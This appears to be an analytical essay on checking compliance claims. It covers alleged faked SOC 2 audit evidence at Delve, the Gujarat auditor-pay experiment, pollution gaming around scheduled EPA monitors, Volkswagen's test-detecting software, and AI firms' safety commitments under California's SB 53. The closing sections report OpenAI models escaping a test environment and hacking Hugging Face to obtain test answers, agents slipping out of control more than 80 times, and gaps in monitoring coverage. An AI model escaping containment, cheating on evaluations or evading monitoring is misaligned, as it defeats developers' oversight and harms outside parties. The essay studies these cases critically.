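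How the files got out matters much less for judging what they show than for deciding whether someone committed a crime. An attacker could have altered them, but Kaushik calls the spreadsheet Delve's own, and the December email confirmed that it linked to draft audit reports. Customers who still have their own drafts could compare them with the leaked copies.

Infinity Compliance (2026) reports that Delve has since parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it. Delve also faces a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed federal class action against Mercor, a recruitment company, that also names Delve as one of Mercor's vendors. The plaintiffs allege that the companies negligently failed to protect the personal information of workers and job seekers. A court could decide that claim without ruling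 on whether anyone invented evidence for SOC 2 reports, which has so far only been alleged and denied.

### What the documents could reveal

A careful reader could have found some of the problems deepdelver describes in a single report. Others appear only when someone compares several reports, and some can't be seen in a finished report at all.

| What deepdelver reports | What a reader would need to notice it |
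|---|---|
| The result for a control about insurance is about security incidents | One report |
| A description covers five sets of criteria, but the tests cover one | One report |
| The same ungrammatical sentence appears in nearly every file | Two or more reports |
| No customer left any of the audited companies | Many reports |
| The auditor's opinion was there before the company's description | An unfinished draft |
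| A board meeting never took place | Someone who would have been at it |
| A company had a security scan but not the deeper test it claimed | The results of the deeper test |

The insurance entry is an example of the first kind. The control was that the company holds insurance against cyberattacks, and the stated result was that this could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. But an auditor can test it at any time by asking to see the policy. A buyer could have noticed this without knowing anything about Delve, and it would have been a reason to ask the auditor about it, though careless editing could also explain the entry.

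The mismatch in the second row came from one customer's report. Its description referred to five areas, including privacy and availability, but the auditor had tested only the security controls. Anyone who read only the description would have thought the audit was much broader than it was. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to check which systems a report covers, when the testing took place, and how independent the auditor was.

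Comparing reports is harder because suppliers keep them confidential. A company that buys software from one Delve customer sees only that customer's report, which looks normal on its own. A bank with 30 start-ups among its suppliers might have noticed the repeated sentences. Reused photographs are also hard to detect without access to many submissions.

Identical wording isn't very informative by itself. An honest auditor who uses a standard list of controls will produce the same list for every client, as Delve argues. A shared list therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Shared text is more surprising in a company's description of its own system, and more surprising still in the results, which depend on what happened at each company.

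The lack of security incidents is the weakest evidence among the repeated results in the 259 Type II files. Suppose a small company has a 99.5% chance of getting through three months without an incident. The chance that 259 such companies all do so is 0.995 to the power of 259, or about 27%, so it could easily happen, and even deepdelver doesn't rule it out.

Another result shared by the files was that no customer had ended its contract during the period. If each company had a 90% chance of losing no customers in three months, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about one in 700 billion. At 99% each, it would be only about 7%. A third shared result was that no company had significantly changed the roles of key staff, which is also hard to believe of so many start-ups.

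These calculations treat the files as 259 separate companies whose results are independent of each other, which can't be quite right if some of the files were tests or duplicates. They make it very likely that the results came from a template and that nobody had filled them in for each company, but they don't settle who is telling the truth. Delve could reply that drafts are meant to contain template results, which the auditor corrects later.

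Testing that reply requires comparing the drafts with the final reports. deepdelver does this for two named companies, reports no change in the text apart from the auditor's signature, and writes that the same is true of the others in the spreadsheet. Two comparisons alone wouldn't be enough, because if auditors had changed the results in 10% of reports, two picked at random would still show no changes 81% of the time. Many customers have both versions, so this is one of the easier parts of the dispute to resolve.

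The drafts that contained an opinion before the customer had described its system are stronger evidence about how the reports were made. An auditor can reasonably list the tests in advance, but writing the results in advance is much harder to defend because nobody can know them yet. A buyer could not have discovered this by reading the final report, which does not show which sections people wrote first.

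Delve's customers published web pages listing their security measures, so these could be compared without a leak. deepdelver analysed 322 of the pages and found that all the customers listing only SOC 2 had the same number of completed measures, including those that had not finished the process. deepdelver also found that a new customer could publish a page with every measure ticked before doing any work. If that is right, such a page had almost no value as evidence, and anyone who spent a day comparing the public pages could have become suspicious. Delve redesigned the pages shortly before the accusations came out and removed the claim that it monitored the measures live, but according to deepdelver, a customer that had done no work could still show every measure as complete.

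### What only access could settle

An auditor can't tell from minutes alone whether a board met. Minutes based on Delve's template would be accurate if the directors met and worked through the agenda, but fabricated if someone filled in a date without a meeting. Minutes are better evidence when they include details that an outsider can check elsewhere. For example, if they record that the board approved a new security budget on 3 May, an auditor can look for the payments that followed. Delve's template left the action items blank and otherwise listed topics that almost any board might discuss.

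Even an auditor who does the work properly can be misled by what the client provides. deepdelver found a report from a different audit firm whose tests and conclusions were clearly specific to the client. But the client's description still contained Delve's standard text, including security measures the auditor had not tested, and the evidence included the familiar board minutes. deepdelver assumes the firm was misled.

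The auditor's working papers would help show who did the testing. If someone checked 20 laptops, the papers should identify the laptops, the date and what the auditor saw. Buyers don't normally see these papers, but they could ask what the audit cost. deepdelver was offered a SOC 2 audit and a certificate for another security standard, ISO 27001, for less than $2,000 together. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work on both, which isn't much time to test dozens of controls.

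Employees could also have answered some of the questions quickly. An auditor who picked ten names from the staff list and asked each person when they had taken the security training would probably have found out whether the records were invented. The auditor would have to choose the names and speak to people without a manager present. If one person said they had not taken the training, they might only have forgotten it.

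According to deepdelver, quite a few large buyers never opened the SOC 2 report from deepdelver's company and just recorded that it existed. Others caught the company simply by asking for the results of its penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company's policies and security page referred to such a test, but it had only run an automated scan for known weaknesses, so it had no results to send. It tried to do the missing work while the buyers waited, and lost several of the deals.

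## Independent checks: who pays the checker and who sees the check coming

A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client, and most other kinds of audit have the same conflict of interest. The resulting distortion is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true figures. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists got much closer to them by sending a second team to measure the same chimneys and drains that the auditors had measured.

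### Auditors who worked for the plants

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor and negotiated the price, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate over an inaccurate report.

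*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

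The researchers hired engineering colleges to recheck the readings at a sample of plants. Auditors in the ordinary system had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys. The colleges found that 59% did.

Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which would not have helped the client. The auditors probably wrote down a narrow pass because it was cheaper than measuring.

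A pass from such an auditor has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose auditors passed all of the 41% of plants that met the limit. They passed 93% altogether, so they must also have passed 52 of every 59 plants that broke it, or 88%. The ratio is then 100/88, or about 1.14. (The researchers chose some of these plants because their auditors also worked in the reformed system described below, so the percentages may not hold exactly for the whole state.)

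### A different paymaster

The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this type of audit. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a random 233 of them to a reformed system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of money raised for the study.
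- Staff from the engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

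Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. They also reduced the bunching of particulate readings just below the limit, though they didn't eliminate it:

| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
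| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that weren't paying them than at plants that were. This suggests that the reformed system didn't simply attract better auditors. It also suggests that higher income alone didn't make auditors more honest, since a firm could have used the extra money to do better work at all its plants.

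About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

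The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face a serious penalty if an auditor reported its pollution honestly.

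Under both systems, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. The reforms made the submitted audits more accurate but did not get more plants to submit them.

### Which change made the difference

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the experiment shows the effect of the whole package but not of each part. There is some separate evidence for the bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no such jump in the ordinary system. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so anything else that changed for those auditors at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. The researchers offer only tentative evidence for backchecks. Auditors in the ordinary system reported more accurately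 when one of their clients had recently been backchecked.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not backchecked can keep the money and go on inventing readings. If auditors are backchecked but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, so a regulator that copies only the cheapest part can't count on the same results.

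More checking isn't necessarily enough either. In a parallel trial, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. In their preliminary results, inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps from a penalty. But the estimated reduction was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest real effect is quite possible.

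The researchers estimate that the audit reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the study.

### Clean air every sixth day

Even in the reformed system, auditors arranged their visits in advance. A plant could burn less fuel that day or switch on equipment it normally left off to save money. An honest auditor would then accurately record unusually low pollution, much as an inspector sees unusually careful rounds when jail deputies know they are being watched.

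American air monitoring has had this problem nationwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for particulates in outdoor air. Many monitors collect them on a filter that a technician has to fetch and send to a laboratory, so to save money, the EPA let hundreds of sites measure only every sixth day and published the dates for the whole year in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate pollution on the days when these monitors were off. At 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, the air was on average 1.6% dirtier on those days, a small gap about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap rose above 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below it.

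It's hard to think of an innocent reason for air to get cleaner every sixth day, since neither the weather nor the working week follows that cycle. Zou found no such gap near monitors that ran every day or near monitors for pollutants without a legal limit, where nobody had a reason to create one. When the EPA retired a monitor that ran every sixth day, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on those days, not moving it to the days in between.

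Some of those people may have worked for local government. If a county breaks the limit, its factories face stricter rules and the state can lose federal highway money. Local agencies issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Zou found that agencies were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which would account for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories. These factories often run below capacity, so they can easily shift work by a day, while a coal power station that runs around the clock can't do so cheaply.

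*Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), a later investigation by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found larger gaps than Zou did, and on different monitoring schedules. For 2014 to 2020, it estimates that pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were off and about 9% higher when three-day monitors were off. Its result for six-day monitors was inconclusive. Zou had found no significant gap for daily or three-day monitors.

 

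Zou's estimate is more reliable than the EPA Office of Inspector General's. Zou's unmonitored days followed a fixed calendar, whereas a daily monitor is off only when something interrupts it, and the interruption may be related to bad air. The inspector general's pollution estimates also blended satellite data with monitor readings, so they may shift just because a monitor is off. The inspector general's analysis didn't exclude wildfires, and the office acknowledges that its simple method may make the figures inaccurate. It found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses didn't support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the inspector general.

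### Cars that could detect a test

Volkswagen's software could detect an official US emissions test as it happened, so the company didn't need to know the date in advance. In the test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the signs the software used: the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

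US regulators already ran their own tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015). More of the same roller tests would have produced the same false passes.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road rather than in the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them on motorways, city streets and hills in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In the laboratory, the first had emitted about half the limit and the second just over a third. The university later identified both cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated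 levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

The extra strain of driving on real roads rather than rollers couldn't easily explain so large a gap. The third car stayed at or below the limit on every route except the hilly one. The road tests also began with warm engines, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally increases emissions.

Tests of three cars could not prove that anyone had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to those cars. But their results prompted the EPA and California's regulator to investigate, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software. The company later pleaded guilty to three felony counts and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty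 in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. The award for the road-test project was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

### Designing a better check

The party under scrutiny should not choose the checker or control the fee. It can still contribute to the cost, for instance through a levy on all plants, as long as a lenient checker earns no more than a strict one. Honest work may cost more. The fee in Gujarat's reformed system was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Random assignment also loses the experience an auditor has built up with a client. A financial auditor may need a long time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields could last more than a year, although this gives auditor and client more time to become friendly. If the authority that assigns auditors would itself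 suffer from bad results, as American local governments do, the conflict of interest shifts to that authority.

Surprise makes it harder to prepare for a check. If a published calendar schedules monitoring every sixth day, a factory with ten dirty days a year can put all ten on unmonitored days. If each day had an independent one-in-six chance of monitoring, the chance of catching at least one dirty day would be about 84%. But random visits are harder to staff, particularly when each involves a technician and a laboratory. Zou also doubts that a random calendar drawn up in advance would stay hidden from local polluters, given the role of local governments.

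The EPA stopped publishing its schedule in December 2024, but state and local agencies still receive it. If the schedule still follows its regular cycle, anyone who sees a technician change a filter can work out the other dates.

Continuous monitoring would leave no gaps between sampling days to exploit, but it is more expensive. In EPA estimates from 1993, daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. Even with daily monitoring, an agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air, since the EPA generally accepts data from 75% of the scheduled samples. An interview published by Resources describes a stricter rule for power stations in the federal Acid Rain Program. If too many readings are missing, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest recent value, which removes the incentive to switch off a monitor. However, this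 rule may make an honest operator with a broken monitor look dirtier than it is.

A second measurement should avoid the weakness of the first. The backcheckers in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors, which was enough to expose invented readings. Repeating the test would have failed with Volkswagen, whose cars were programmed to recognise it. But an alternative method is often less precise. The satellite Zou used passed over once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measured the whole column of air above a square 10 kilometres wide. Such data can reveal a pattern across a thousand sites but can't show which factory caused the pollution.

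Less precise measurements can still help inspectors decide where to look. In one review of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency would submit about 446,000 data points for fine particulates alone over the three years under review. The EPA agreed to build, by January 2026, a screening tool that would flag suspicious sites.

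Finally, checkers need to face a penalty if their reports are wrong. Gujarat could already take away an auditor's certificate, but without backchecks it had little chance of proving that a reading was false. Tying pay to accuracy can penalize honest auditors. Pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and a backcheck, so an honest auditor may look careless unless the comparison covers many readings. Because the bonus scheme ranked auditors against each other, a quarter of them would get the lowest rate even if all were honest. That rate, 35,000 rupees, was less than the estimated cost of auditing a textile plant, which could tempt an auditor to skip measurements again.

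Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might also become corrupt and start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than the two-year trial. A regulator could test for this by occasionally slipping them a wastewater sample whose pollution level it already knows.

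## What AI companies' published documents show about their safety commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept the commitments, and only one of the eight, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Outsiders checking compliance therefore have to start with what the companies chose to put online.

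### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks them against documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run a copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies got nothing. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but that would require the other five companies to share 11 points, and none of them got more than two of the three available.)

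The seventh commitment includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The White House didn't say what that meant, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own test. A company gets the point if its documents name such a team and indicate that the team has adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the whole group then settled those disagreements.

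Only Google and Inflection received the point for trust and safety teams. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, received zero for this item. Google's and Inflection's documents described safety assessments before a launch and teams with the authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

OpenAI scored zero because the researchers found no public document that met their test. Its team may still have had power under arrangements that OpenAI kept private. A company that practiced decoupling, by publishing a page about its team's right to stop a launch and then overruling the team every time, would still get the point.

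The score therefore measures disclosure, and what we can infer from it about conduct depends on why companies publish. Companies have a legitimate reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since the description could help a thief. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of companies guard their weights well. If 40% of these careful companies publish enough to get a point, and 20% of the careless ones do too, a point raises the probability that a company is careful from 60% to 75%, while a zero lowers it only to 53%.

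Wang and colleagues accept that companies may keep promises without publishing the evidence. But they think most could publish more without weakening their security, because at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights.

Some points were easy to get. Eight of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, so they automatically got all four points for labelling such material as AI-made, which equals Apple's total score. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, and such reporting also helps advertise the models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict it.

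Later trackers mostly rely on the same kind of material. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, runs one called Watchtower, which follows changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of Watchtower's cases from 2026.

Google's safety framework promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional safety evaluations and that they confirmed the launch was safe. That may well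 be true, but outsiders can't tell from the reply what Google tested or how the model did.

### What California's law adds

Since January 2026, breaking a published promise can also be illegal in California. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law also forbids them to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's threshold for such a risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

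The ban on misleading statements has an exception for those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). As worded, the exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied but would still have failed to comply.

The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation and cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If holding back a model for a week would cost a developer $50 million, a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. But the state might be able to count several violations, and an official finding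 of dishonesty could cost a company far more in lost customers than in fines.

Finding out whether a company has broken its commitments is probably the harder part. Before the law passed, an analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that it "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). This overlooks companies' duty to comply with their frameworks, but it fairly describes what the state can enforce most easily. An official can easily see that a framework is missing, but needs evidence from inside the company to discover that it skipped a safeguard.

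Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers write these summaries themselves and must send them every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also extends protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An employee who has seen the company skip a safeguard may be the state's best source of information about it.

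Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance document defines levels of risk but doesn't tie any binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had praised the law for leaving developers flexibility.

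OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary for the EU's code of practice on AI, and explains that the company's older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. An outsider may have to work out whether the law covers a promise before asking whether the company kept it.

### One clause, two readings

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned a few lines in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

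One column of the table lists what OpenAI must do about such a model, including having safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model itself acting against its developer's intentions, not against malicious users.

The column beside it describes the risks, including that a model with both High cyber capability and "long-range autonomy" could get around OpenAI's own controls. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

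On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new programming model, the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High but could not rule it out, so it applied the label as a precaution. The introduction refers to "activating the associated safeguards".

Later in the same report, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop harmful actions as they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

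The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it in future versions.

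There are reasonable arguments for both readings. The column that lists the safeguards doesn't make them conditional on autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any field. The cybersecurity row would add little to that entry if it applied only to autonomous models. In OpenAI's favour, the neighbouring column describes the risk that these safeguards would reduce as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so the safeguards can reasonably be read as applying only where that risk is present.

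Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow its plan. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is a more neutral source, published in April 2025, ten months before the dispute. It summarised the table row as the Midas Project does, but added the word "probably". I think this mildly supports both the Midas Project's reading and OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear.

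Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it and on what the model could do. The table assumes that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale.

| Reading of the framework | Model had long-range autonomy | Model lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Every High cyber model needs the safeguards | Broken | Broken |
| Only models with long-range autonomy need them | Broken | Kept |

Better tests of the model could show only which column is right. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy measures instead. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

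OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two cases. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out. It could not measure long-range autonomy well, but it concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked it. That conclusion may have been correct, but it also meant that OpenAI did not have to apply the extra safeguards.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. That criticism holds under either reading of the rule, because a company that interprets its rule while applying it can choose an interpretation it satisfies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

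### Had the models become "Critical"?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable, unreleased model, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*.

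The attack revived the February argument because Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought these models clearly had long-range autonomy. It also raised the question of whether they had reached Critical, the framework's higher level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

A model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, across many systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack by itself. The attack on Hugging Face provided evidence on both, but much of the definition remained open to argument:

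| Wording of the threshold | What the attack showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| "without human intervention" | Agents attacked for more than two days without human direction | Very little |
| "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | They exploited at least one unknown flaw | Whether they could also exploit the most severe kinds |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They escaped OpenAI's environment and entered another company's | How many systems are "many", and which are critical |
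| "novel strategies" | They broke into another company to cheat on a test | How new a strategy has to be |

Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but conceded that the phrase about severity levels left room for dispute. The phrase might require, for example, an exploit that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

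OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reported that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capabilities as High. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical, but Astra was not involved in the attack. The post gave no separate rating for the unreleased model that was involved.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra had also stopped until they met new security requirements, but some of its training and evaluation continued.

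It is hard to say whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised. Development of Astra did not stop completely. But OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework doesn't make clear whether that requires a halt. The promised halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and the clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree that they are suitable.

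### What the state learned by asking

California had more power to get answers than the Midas Project or a reporter. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

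The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and that its conduct created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on the allegations, and a ruling might not settle what the Preparedness Framework required.

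NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to state investigators that its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Such an admission is easier to believe than a claim of compliance, but the number depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, and it doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

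California complains that it otherwise received little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to the complaint as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company points to its technical report, a separate independent report it commissioned, and stronger safeguards.

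Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. That may not happen if the parties settle first. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

OpenAI's documents also show how an accurate statement can leave a false impression. In February the system card described a large monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through standard software. In August OpenAI explained that its monitoring had not covered all runs, in training or otherwise, in which a model could use tools. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the first could easily have assumed that OpenAI was monitoring all its agents, including those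 in tests.

### Promises that no evidence can settle

Suppose a landlord promises to test the smoke alarms "with appropriate frequency" and submits an accurate log that shows a test every four months. Nobody can say whether the landlord kept the promise. A camera in every flat wouldn't help, because the promise doesn't define "appropriate". If the landlord had promised monthly tests, the same log would prove that the landlord broke the promise.

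Much of the argument about Critical capability is of the first kind. More evidence about the Hugging Face attack could establish how many systems the agents entered, but not how many count as "many". In such cases, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for compliance until somebody defines compliance. The company usually does this, often after it knows the result.

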